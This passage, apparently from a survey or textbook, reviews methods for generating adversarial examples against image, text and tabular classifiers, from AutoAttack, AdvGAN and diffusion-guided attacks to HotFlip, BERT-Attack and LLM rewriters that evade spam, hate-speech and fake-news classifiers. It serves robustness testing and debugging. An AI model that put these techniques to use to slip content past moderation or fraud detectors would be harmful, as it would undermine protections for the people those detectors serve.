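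∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes.

Suppose three classes have raw scores of 10, 5 and 2, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.993. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest, but 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1 and the others to exactly 0. Both parts of the gradient vanish, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust because its scores are large.

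Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed this by replacing the loss with a ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third highest).

The ratio loss is −0.625 for the scores 10, 5 and 2, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step with an adaptive one, in a version called APGD. The step starts at 2ε and is halved at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, APGD continues from the best image so far. The new loss mattered more than the new step rule. Across 43 defended models, APGD with the cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, only slightly below the 54.84% left by a well-tuned PGD with momentum. APGD with the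 ratio loss left 48.53%.

They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which became a standard test of robustness for image classifiers. It runs APGD with each of the two losses, then FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and then Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. Square Attack needs no gradients and uses up to 5,000 queries per image. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, and the user has no settings to tune.

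The table shows why testing with one attack is not enough. It gives the share of test images that three defended CIFAR-10 networks still classified correctly when attacks could change each pixel by at most about 8/255.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 87.03% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 58.12% | 49.25% | 53.29% |
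| Q | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| R | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The attacks give roughly similar results on P. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy of Q, the network with the numerical problem. On R, FAB finds no failures, while Square Attack, which uses random patches, outperforms every gradient attack. The likely cause is gradient masking, where a network has many adversarial examples near its inputs but following its gradients does not find them.

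In 2020, Croce and Hein tested 49 such models from recent papers. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Unlike these defended models, an ordinary classifier has no defence to mask its gradients, so plain PGD is usually enough to make it fail.

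### A network that outputs the change

Every attack described so far starts from scratch on each image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to produce an adversarial image in one pass. Their system, AdvGAN, has three networks. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a change G(x). The discriminator D learns to tell altered images from real ones. The target model f, which stays fixed, classifies x + G(x).

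The generator's loss has three terms:

- L_adv = E[ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t)], the target model's loss for the chosen wrong class t. It falls as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.
- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))], the usual contest of a GAN. The discriminator raises this number by separating real from altered images, and the generator lowers it by making them hard to separate.
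- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)], a penalty on changes longer than c. Shorter changes cost nothing.

E means the average over the training images. The full loss is L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge, where α and β set the balance between the terms. Like the weighted sum in the bank's genetic algorithm, it combines misclassification, realism and distance in one formula, but α and β are used once, to train a network, instead of to rank candidates in every search.

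Training the generator requires gradients through the target model, but the trained generator works without access to it. Xiao and colleagues reported that the generator produced 1,000 altered images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation method. These times exclude training. On MNIST, the success rate was 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator, so training against the discriminator improved the attack as well as the images' appearance.

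They also attacked models without using their gradients, by training an imitation of the target and running AdvGAN on that. When the imitation was trained only on ordinary images, the attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network 10.3% of the time. They then alternated between updating the generator and retraining the imitation on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images, which raised the rate to 78.5%. The first imitation had presumably matched the target on ordinary images but not on altered ones, where the attack needed a match.

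AdvGAN did much less well against a model that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples, and the model still classified 88.93% of the altered digits correctly. A fast generator doesn't much help a developer who has already dealt with the easy failures. AdvGAN also keeps its changes to each image within the same small limit as PGD, so it mainly finds the same kinds of failure faster.

### Searching a space of images

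To avoid pixel noise, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) searches over a GAN's latent codes instead of over pixels. An ordinary GAN turns a latent code, which is a short list of random numbers, into an image that resembles its training data. Changing the code slightly changes the image slightly, perhaps thickening a stroke or narrowing a building. For MNIST, a code of 64 numbers replaces 784 pixels.

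The search should begin at the code for a particular image, and a GAN doesn't provide one. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained an inverter, I, to turn images back into codes. Its loss measures two round trips:

E[‖G(I(x)) − x‖] + λE[‖z − I(G(z))‖].

In the first, a real image goes to a code and back, and in the second, a random code goes to an image and back. The adversarial example is then G(z*), where z* is the closest to I(x) of all the codes whose images get a different prediction from x.

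Their basic search works outwards from the starting code:

1. Compute z′ = I(x) and set the radius r to zero.
2. Draw 5,000 random changes with lengths between r and r + 0.01, add each to z′, generate the images and query the target model.
3. If every prediction matches the original, raise r by 0.01 and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the failing image whose code is closest to z′.

This method needs only the target's predicted labels, so it can test a random forest as easily as a neural network. A genetic algorithm could search the same codes. The method takes many queries. Zhao and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.24 for a small random forest, and reaching that distance takes about 124 rounds, or 620,000 queries, for a single digit. A second version starts with a wide radius and repeatedly narrows it, which made the search about four times faster.

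The failures are easier to interpret than noise. In one case, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, an early neural network, predict 3. A developer can act on that, for example by checking how many faint 5s the training data contain. In a small study with 20 digits, people judged the altered images more natural than FGSM's in 78% of comparisons.

The results on photographs were less clear. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate churches from towers, and it was right only 71.3% of the time. To change the prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case replaced a tree with a tower. The new prediction may therefore be correct, but the search can't detect this because it tests only whether the prediction changed.

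### No starting image

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the starting image altogether. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image x for which

o(x) ≠ f(x),

where o(x) is the label that people would give it. The definition contains no ε and no original. Their example is a stop sign manufactured to fool a classifier, perhaps with a different font or size, instead of an existing sign with stickers on it.

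The correct label now has to come from the generator. Song and colleagues used a GAN that takes a class as well as a random code, so that asking for a 4 should produce a 4. To find a 4 that the target model reads as a 9, they drew a random code z⁰ and adjusted a copy of it, z, to minimise the sum of three terms, with weights on the second and third:

- L₀ = −log f(9 | g(z, 4)), which falls as the target model becomes more confident that the generated image is a 9.
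- L₁ = the average of max(0, |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε) over the entries of the code, which keeps z near its random start.
- L₂ = −log c(4 | g(z, 4)), where c is a second classifier trained with the generator. This term falls as c becomes more confident that the image is a 4.

Without L₁, every search for a given class might end at the same image, so here the distance limit provides variety. L₂ helps keep the image a 4. This assumes that c and the target model make different mistakes.

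The search follows gradients back through the target model and then the generator. Song and colleagues explain its success by applying Goodfellow's linear argument to the code. If the target's score is roughly linear in the code, small changes to many entries add up. This is a gradient attack on the generator's inputs, so the two neural approaches overlap.

Song and colleagues asked five people to label each generated image and counted it as a success only if the majority chose the intended class. Against networks trained on PGD examples, the success rates were 85.2% for MNIST, 84.2% for photographs of house numbers and 91.1% for classifying faces as male or female. PGD's rates were 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%. The higher rates show that networks trained against small changes to real images still misclassify many images that are further from real ones. They aren't evidence of a better search,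 because PGD had to stay within a small distance of a real image and Song's method did not.

They also fooled two MNIST networks with mathematical guarantees. One was guaranteed to make errors on at most 5.8% of the images when each pixel changed by up to 0.1. People confirmed that 88.8% of the unrestricted images made for that network were genuine failures. The guarantee still holds because it covers only changes to existing images, not new ones.

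### Steering a diffusion model

These GAN results come from 2017 and 2018, and most involve digits or small photographs. Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which can produce large, detailed images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, often guided by a text prompt.

Each cleaning step gives an attacker a chance to intervene. Let μ(xₜ) be the slightly cleaner image that the model would produce from the noisy image xₜ. In simplified form, a steered step is

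xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + k·gₜ,

where gₜ is the direction that makes a wrong class more likely and k sets the strength of the push. The target model can't say much about an image full of noise, so the method usually evaluates it on an estimate of the finished picture. The remaining steps then clean up after each push, and tend to turn raw noise into something that looks like part of the scene.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several variants. AdvDiff adds one adversarial term to the cleaning steps and another to the initial noise. Another method perturbs the estimated picture at each step but masks the most important regions to preserve the main object. A third runs PGD on the pixels and, after every step, uses a diffusion model as a kind of second projection to pull the result back towards natural images.

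With white-box access, gₜ comes from backpropagation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, estimate it from queries instead. They start with a photograph and run the last five of 20 cleaning steps in reverse, which gives a partly noisy version that the model can turn back into the photograph. On the way back, they pause at each step and try small random changes u₁, …, u_q. If S is the logarithm of the probability that the target model gives to its most likely wrong class, their best-performing version estimates the direction as

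ĝ = (1/qη) Σ [S(x + ηu ₖ) − S(x)]u ₖ.

The estimate moves towards changes that raise S and away from those that lower it. The method then takes small steps along the signs of ĝ, within a fixed limit. This limit applies to the compressed representation that the diffusion model works on, not to the pixels.

They tested 11 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, on 1,000 photographs. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. A lower score is better, and the unaltered photographs scored 57.8.

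| Method | Queries to the target, per image | Accuracy left, average of 11 models | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| PI-FGSM, on pixels | 0 | 44.3% | 94.0 |
| *NatADiff*, by diffusion | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA-GC, by diffusion | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, with guidance | up to 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

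The drop in accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1% means that the attack made the models misclassify roughly 86% of the images they had classified correctly, with hardly any loss of image quality by this measure. The attack used at most 720 queries per image. The diffusion model adds ten noise predictions, besides the computation needed to reverse the photograph and tune the model to reconstruct it.

However, the comparison with the other attacks is uneven. Those attacks never query the target. Instead, they build the images on a different classifier and rely on the failures carrying over, so Chen and colleagues had much more information. Someone debugging their own model has the gradients as well and would have no reason to use either approach in this form. The experiment is more useful as evidence that an attack can be built into a diffusion model without visibly degrading the image.

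The "guidance" in the last row steers the image towards the runner-up class, using what the diffusion model has learned about how that class looks. It has little effect alone. On ResNet-50, one of the 11 classifiers, accuracy was 85.2% with guidance alone, 20.8% with the queried changes alone and 14.2% with both. Guidance also introduces features of the other class, a serious drawback because the method depends on the correct label staying the same. Chen and colleagues offer an alternative that searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation. With 60 queries per step for the main attack, this alternative raised the FID by at most 0.7.

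They also found a practical problem with a rival method that uses only the predicted label. This method moves along the boundary between two classes towards the original photograph, so its results sit almost exactly on the boundary, and many of them returned to the correct class when saved as ordinary 8-bit images. More queries made this worse, with accuracy on ResNet-50 rising from 37.9% at 360 queries to 45.2% at 7,200. A debugging tool should therefore save each failure, reload it and query the model again.

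### Near an image or far from it

Under the usual limit of 8/255, PGD cannot produce an image with different lighting or a different pose, however long it runs, because each pixel can change by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening a photograph by 0.1 exceeds this limit, though most people would hardly notice the change. Moving a striped shirt sideways by one stripe can change its pixels from black to white.

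Raising the limit doesn't solve this, because PGD then adds more noise. In their 2018 experiments, Song and colleagues raised PGD's limit to 0.31, where its success rate against one of the guaranteed networks matched that of their own method, at about 86%. They then showed people an altered digit next to a real one. People picked out the generated digit less often than PGD's, 76.8% of the time compared with 92.9%, but still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

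*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar contrast for laser scans of road scenes, stored as images in which each pixel is a distance. FGSM and a version of PGD left fine noise across the whole scan. Steered diffusion changed the scene's geometry more but kept its surfaces smooth. A real scanner is much more likely to record an oddly shaped scene than carefully arranged noise in every pixel.

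Attacks that use diffusion models don't always create new scenes. Chen and colleagues reverse only the last quarter of the diffusion process, so most of the photograph's composition is already fixed when the attack begins. *NatADiff* (2025) starts from pure noise with a prompt that names both the true class and a chosen wrong one, which leaves pose, background and lighting open. However, it has no original photograph, which would be the easiest evidence of the correct label.

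A generator is also limited to the kinds of images it has learned to produce. One trained on daytime streets will rarely produce a night scene, so searching its outputs doesn't test how the classifier behaves at night. Some classes may also be harder to generate than others. When Song and colleagues generated images of the digit 1, people accepted only 48.3% of those made for one guaranteed network and 57.3% for the other, compared with more than 80% for every other digit.

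PGD and AutoAttack are better for comparing two versions of a model, because developers can test both on the same images with the same perturbation limit. A generator search has no fixed limit, and its success rate depends on the generator as well as the model. It is better for finding out what kinds of images the model gets wrong, because a faint stroke or a narrow roof suggests a cause, while pixel noise usually doesn't.

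## How do neural methods generate adversarial text?

A neural network that processes text first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. An attack can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, just as it can with pixels, but small steps don't produce a different word. If the embedding of "good" is (0.8, 0.3), a small PGD step might end at (0.79, 0.31), which doesn't correspond to any word, and the nearest word is still "good".

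An attack on text therefore has to replace one word with another, and a single replacement can change the correct label, just as a single change to a table can. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie".

Neural methods generate adversarial text in three main ways. Some use gradients to choose among whole words or characters, some take suggestions from a language model, and some rewrite the whole sentence.

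### Scoring swaps with the gradient

HotFlip uses one-hot encoding for each position in a text, with one entry for every symbol in the vocabulary. When symbol b replaces symbol a at position i, the estimated change in the loss L is

score = ∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a),

and HotFlip looks for the swap with the highest score. In a model that reads whole words, this is the same as

score = gᵢ · (e_b − e_a),

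where e_a and e_b are the two words' embeddings and gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

In this example with invented numbers, a sentiment classifier, which decides whether a text is positive or negative, gives "The film was good" a 0.80 probability of being positive, which corresponds to a loss of 0.22.

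| Swap | Change in embedding | Gradient at that word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → bad | (−1.5, −0.1) | (−1.0, 0.5) | 1.45 |
| good → decent | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−1.0, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| good → terrific | (0.2, 0.1) | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.15 |
| film → flick | (−0.4, −0.2) | (−0.4, −0.8) | 0.32 |

"Bad" has the highest score, but it changes the sentence's meaning to negative. To avoid such swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues require the two words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. They also don't replace words like "the" or swap a word for another form of itself. In the example, "good" and "bad" have a similarity of −0.80, while "good" and "decent" have a similarity of 0.87.

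Changing "good" to "decent" should raise the loss to 0.67, which is a probability of 0.51, so the classifier would still be barely correct. The search makes the swap anyway and computes the gradients again. Suppose the actual probability is 0.55, because the loss isn't linear, and "film → flick" now scores 0.30. The estimated probability after both swaps is 0.41. If the classifier labels "The flick was decent" as negative, the search has found an adversarial example, because the sentence is still mildly positive.

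The score is only an estimate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a swap is a large one. However, scoring takes very little computation. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, this four-word sentence has about 80,000 possible swaps, and HotFlip scores them all with one forward and one backward pass through the network. To combine several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts after each swap and continues from those.

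Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time. They tested it on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, where it succeeded on 98.16% of the articles using only character swaps. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label an article about Soweto as science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. Such a classifier builds its representation of a word from the letters, so a typo that people would usually recognise can place the word near an unrelated one. For example, the representation of "loral", an altered "local", was closest to that of "moral".

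Word swaps were much harder. On film reviews, the rules about similar meaning left only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The rules exclude most swaps before the search begins, so this low count doesn't show that the classifier was robust. In one negative review, a swap changed a "good" name for a film to a "terrific" name, and the classifier then labelled the whole review positive. The classifier seems to have given too much weight to single positive words.

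### Searching over mixtures of words

HotFlip makes one jump at a time. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid jumping until the end by letting each position hold a mixture of words. Their method is called GBDA. For a text with n tokens (words or pieces of words) and a vocabulary of V tokens, it adjusts an n × V table of numbers, Θ. The softmax function turns row i into probabilities πᵢ, and the network receives the average embedding

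e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j).

With the invented embeddings, a position that is 90% "good" and 10% "decent" has the embedding (0.77, 0.33). A small change to Θ now changes the loss slightly, so ordinary gradient descent works.

The danger is that a mixture might fool the network when none of the actual words would. Guo and colleagues therefore add noise during the search, using a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

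π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

Here gᵢⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution and T is the temperature. Across draws, the noise makes each token score highest in proportion to its probability. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the top token, so the network's input is close to real text.

GBDA minimises the average over these draws of

max(0, z_y − highest wrong score + κ) + λ₁·NLL + λ₂·(1 − BERTScore).

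The first term falls to zero once the target model scores a wrong class at least κ higher than the correct one. NLL is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, so the NLL term discourages broken grammar. BERTScore uses context-dependent embeddings to match each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text, so the last term penalises changes in meaning.

The search starts with most of the probability on the original text. With a vocabulary of 30,000, Guo and colleagues' two starting values give each original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. After 100 steps with ten draws each, they sample up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and query the target until it makes a mistake. The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that developers can train further as a classifier, from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0%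 on IMDB film reviews. Each example took about 20 seconds.

These penalties discourage changes in meaning but can't rule them out. Guo and colleagues also tested entailment, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one attack they report as successful, the premise says that pesticide levels should stay below official limits where these exist. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a hypothesis about pesticides in water, and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The change reverses the meaning of the hypothesis, so the new answer may well be right.

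The target may also split GBDA's text into different pieces from the ones GBDA chose. For example, GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which make "juicy", but the target's software could split the word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found a mismatch in about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy only after converting the pieces back to text and splitting it again.

### Suggestions from a masked language model

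Gradients show which words would raise the loss, but they don't measure whether those words fit the sentence. A masked language model learns to predict missing words from the words on both sides. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsense, while swaps guided by a masked language model are much more readable and still succeed.

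Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use BERT itself to suggest replacements, including when the target is a classifier built from BERT. The attack needs the target's scores but no gradients:

1. Hide each word in turn and measure how much the target's score for the correct class falls.
2. Rank the words by this fall and keep only the most important ones, up to a set percentage of the text.
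3. Run BERT on the sentence and take its K most likely words for each position.
4. Remove function words and, when the task is sentiment, antonyms listed in a dictionary.
5. Try each suggestion for the most important word. If the target makes a mistake, stop. Otherwise, keep the suggestion that lowers the correct score most and move to the next word.

In step 3, BERT receives the complete sentence with no words hidden. Given only "I like the" followed by a blank, it would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". Leaving the word in place keeps the suggestions closer to the original word, and BERT needs to run only once. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing them takes more computation. With 50 suggestions for each of three pieces, there are 125,000 combinations to rank.

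The ranking in step 2 makes the attack more effective. On an entailment dataset, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, but only to 20.2% when it took them in random order.

The table compares BERT-Attack with GBDA on classifiers built from BERT. In the version of GBDA shown here, Guo and colleagues ran the search on a different model, GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on BERT.

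| Data | BERT-Attack: accuracy before and after | Queries | GBDA through GPT-2: accuracy before and after | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% → 5.1% | 273 | 97.3% → 2.6% | 43 |
| IMDB reviews | 90.9% → 11.4% | 454 | 93.0% → 8.5% | 116 |
| AG News | 94.2% → 10.6% | 213 | 95.1% → 8.8% | 107 |

GBDA looks better throughout, but the different starting accuracies suggest that the two attacks were tested on different copies of BERT. Guo and colleagues list BERT-Attack's results as if the target were the same, although the figures are identical to those in Li's paper. GBDA's query counts also leave out the search on GPT-2, which uses 1,000 draws per text. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker on offline models that need little compute, also counts only the queries made during the attack. For someone debugging their own model, running time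 may be a fairer measure, and BERT-Attack's 16 seconds per film review is close to GBDA's 20.

Some of the errors BERT-Attack causes seem to be plainly the classifier's fault. Changing "story" to "plot" in an angry review of a *Northanger Abbey* adaptation made the classifier call the review positive. Other cases are less clear because the changes may have made the original label wrong. People agreed with that label for only 70% of the altered entailment pairs, compared with 90% of the unaltered ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or irrelevant words.

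Word swaps can badly garble a sentence when the attack has access only to the target classifier's labels. In one example from *LBA* (2026), an attack called LeapAttack altered a description of a film escaping its clichés, replacing "manages to escape the shackles" with "stewardship to leakage the shackles". The classifier labelled the result negative, but the correct label is unclear. The paper's examples may not be typical, because the designers of a competing attack chose them.

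Examples made with BERT-Attack are still used to test language models. *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite, includes 576 prompts from Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark that contains such examples. A fixed set of prompts makes models easy to compare, but it isn't tailored to the weaknesses of a new model.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to rewrite a sentence with a chosen grammatical structure. Such rewrites can test whether a classifier handles a different word order, which swapping words one at a time can't. The training data was more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each made up of an original and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser labelled the structure of every sentence. Given one sentence of a pair and the structure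 of the other, the network learned to produce the other sentence.

To attack a classifier, they generated up to ten versions of each sentence from common structures, and removed those that shared too few words with the original or differed too much in meaning. If the classifier got the original right and at least one version wrong, they counted the sentence as broken. This happened for 41.8% of film review sentences, compared with 20.2% when the versions were made by translating into Czech and back. One successful attack changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The words are almost the same, so the classifier must depend on their order in a way it shouldn't.

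The paraphrase network caused these failures without using the classifier's output, but later generators did use the target classifier. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) trains a VAE against a fixed classifier, with discriminators that push the VAE's output towards realistic text of the intended class. After training, the VAE can generate any number of new texts.

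Zhao and colleagues also applied their search over latent codes to sentences. In one example, the premise described a man grilling, and the original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicted it. When the search changed the hypothesis to "The man is walking by the dog", one classifier labeled it as implied by the premise. They also used the method to look for sentences whose verbs a translation system omitted in German. The system's translation of one such sentence, "People sitting in a living room eating", left out "eating".

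The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) combines gradients with a text generator. It extends HotFlip, a gradient-based method, to find trigger words that make a fact checker fail. Adding a trigger to an existing claim produced nonsense, so GPT-2 instead wrote a new claim from a piece of evidence and included the trigger. The fact checker performed 23.8% worse on these claims than on the originals.

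Rewriting makes the usual counts of changed words less useful. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that review scientific papers, measures the characters changed as a share of the average length of the original and rewritten sentences. When an attack rewrote the style of whole sentences, this figure exceeded 130%, although a BERTScore of 0.86 suggested much of the meaning had survived.

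### Language models as attackers

Modern language models can rewrite a text when instructed to, without special training. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used them in *From Insight to Exploit* to attack classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The classifiers were two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, given instructions for the task but no further training.

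Their main method, Dynamic Deceptor, uses several language model calls. One call explains why the target gave its answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third follows these to rewrite the text. Another call scores how similar the new text is to the original. If the target still gives the right answer or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, up to eight times. Static Deceptor uses less compute by skipping the first two calls, and gives the rewriting call the same kind of feedback each round. Both methods need only the label the target outputs.

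| Task | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama, Dynamic | Llama, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam, second dataset | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

With GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of 7 cents per input and Static Deceptor 1.5 cents. At those averages, each success on spam text messages cost about 14 cents with the dynamic method and 6 cents with the static one. The two success rates are closer on the other tasks, so the static method's price advantage is even larger there.

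However, these success rates depend on an unreliable similarity check. Static Deceptor scored higher on spam with Llama partly because Llama gave high similarity scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original message. The rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive, and some of the rewritten fake news contained new fictional events. If a rewritten comment is no longer hateful, a classifier that lets it through is correct, so the 96.8% success rate for hate speech probably overstates the classifier's errors. Sultana and colleagues recommend adding human oversight.

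Their manual inspection also found a clearer fault in Detoxify, a separate toxicity classifier, which gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence saying that calling someone a particular insult is inappropriate. The classifier had apparently responded to the insult without accounting for the meaning of the sentence.

### Keeping the correct label

One way to make the check stricter is to use several models. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, test an entailment classifier by having Llama 4 Scout write new hypotheses. The prompt contains a premise, the intended label and three examples from the training data, one for each label. VAULT keeps a hypothesis h for premise p and label y only if

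M(p, h) ≠ y and v₁ = v₂ = v₃ = y,

where M is the classifier and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the answers of three other language models. Kazoom and colleagues say that unanimity guarantees the most accurate labels, but it only guarantees that the three models agree. They may share a mistake with the writer, and the rule also throws away difficult cases where the classifier is wrong and one of the judges is too.

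*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses other models in a similar way for question answering. It rewords multiple-choice questions so that one language model changes from the right answer to a wrong one while two others stay right. If the rewording had changed the correct answer, the other two would probably have changed theirs too. The method therefore looks only for weaknesses specific to one model.

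In some tasks, a text's tone can change without changing its correct label. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone, with instructions to keep every fact and add no new claims. An article's tone doesn't affect whether it is true, so the label should stay correct unless the model doesn't follow the instructions and alters a fact. The same change would ruin a test of a sentiment classifier, where the label depends on tone.

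Another option is to keep the question unchanged and add distracting documents. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025), a language model writes a similar question with a different answer, then spreads that answer over at least three extra documents. A system must ignore these documents to answer the original question. The correct answer stays the same as long as the new documents don't overlap with the original ones, and the prompt forbids such overlap.

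Other methods rely on the tested model's own answers. *MultiQ&A* (2025) uses language model agents to reword questions from a pool of 365,000 and measures how much the answers vary, mainly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Varying answers suggest a problem only if the reworded questions keep the same meaning. For entailment, a second thesis, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), therefore keeps a rewording only if the tested classifier predicts that the original and new sentences imply each other. As with ExpGA's pairs of rows, different answers for the two sentences, given the same premise, then reveal an error even when the correct label is unknown. However, the method misses cases where the classifier fails to recognize a good paraphrase.

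## Can gradients and generative networks find adversarial rows?

In tables, as in text, some values can't change by a small amount, which is a problem for gradient attacks designed for images. These attacks also don't account for fixed columns or the relations between columns.

The attack can handle fixed columns by leaving them out of the gradient, but categories are harder. Suppose a one-hot group for home ownership starts at (1, 0, 0) and PGD can move each entry by at most 0.2. It might reach (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which rounds back to the original category. A limit above 0.5 would allow a switch, but it would also let an age column that runs from 18 to 90 move by more than 36 years. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar imbalance for straight-line distance. An attack must either leave most categories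 unchanged or allow very large changes in other columns.

Relations between columns cause the most trouble. The invented loan has a term of 36 months and an instalment of 332.14. If the gradient favours a longer term and a lower instalment, and each step is 0.05 of a column's range (240 months for the term, 2,000 for the instalment), one step of PGD changes the term to 48 months and the instalment to 232.14. The formula gives an instalment of 263.34 for that term. Both columns moved in the right direction, but the sign function gave them the same scaled step, and the instalment should have moved less.

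Simonetto and colleagues tried PGD on the same two neural networks they attacked with MOEVA. They then added a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver searched for a valid row close to PGD's final result and within the allowed distance of the original row. Their own gradient attack, C-PGD, is in the last row of the table.

| Attack | LCLD: wrong answer | LCLD: rules obeyed | LCLD: both | CTU-13: wrong answer | CTU-13: rules obeyed | CTU-13: both |
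|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% | 17.57% | 0% | 0% |

On CTU-13, the network traffic dataset, PGD fooled the model every time but never produced a valid row. The solver then made every row valid, but the model classified them all correctly again. The solver doesn't take the model's output into account, so it can undo the change that caused the error.

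On the LCLD loan data, the solver rarely found a valid row. A valid row always existed, because the original row obeys every rule and is at distance zero. Non-linear rules, such as the instalment formula, presumably made the search difficult.

PGD also had trouble causing wrong answers on the loans. Even ignoring the rules, it succeeded on only 22.20% of them, while MOEVA succeeded on 99.90% within the same distance.

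### Putting the rules into the loss

C-PGD uses the same penalties as MOEVA, but subtracts them from the loss that PGD tries to increase:

maximise L(θ, x + d, y) − Σ penalty(x + d, ωᵢ).

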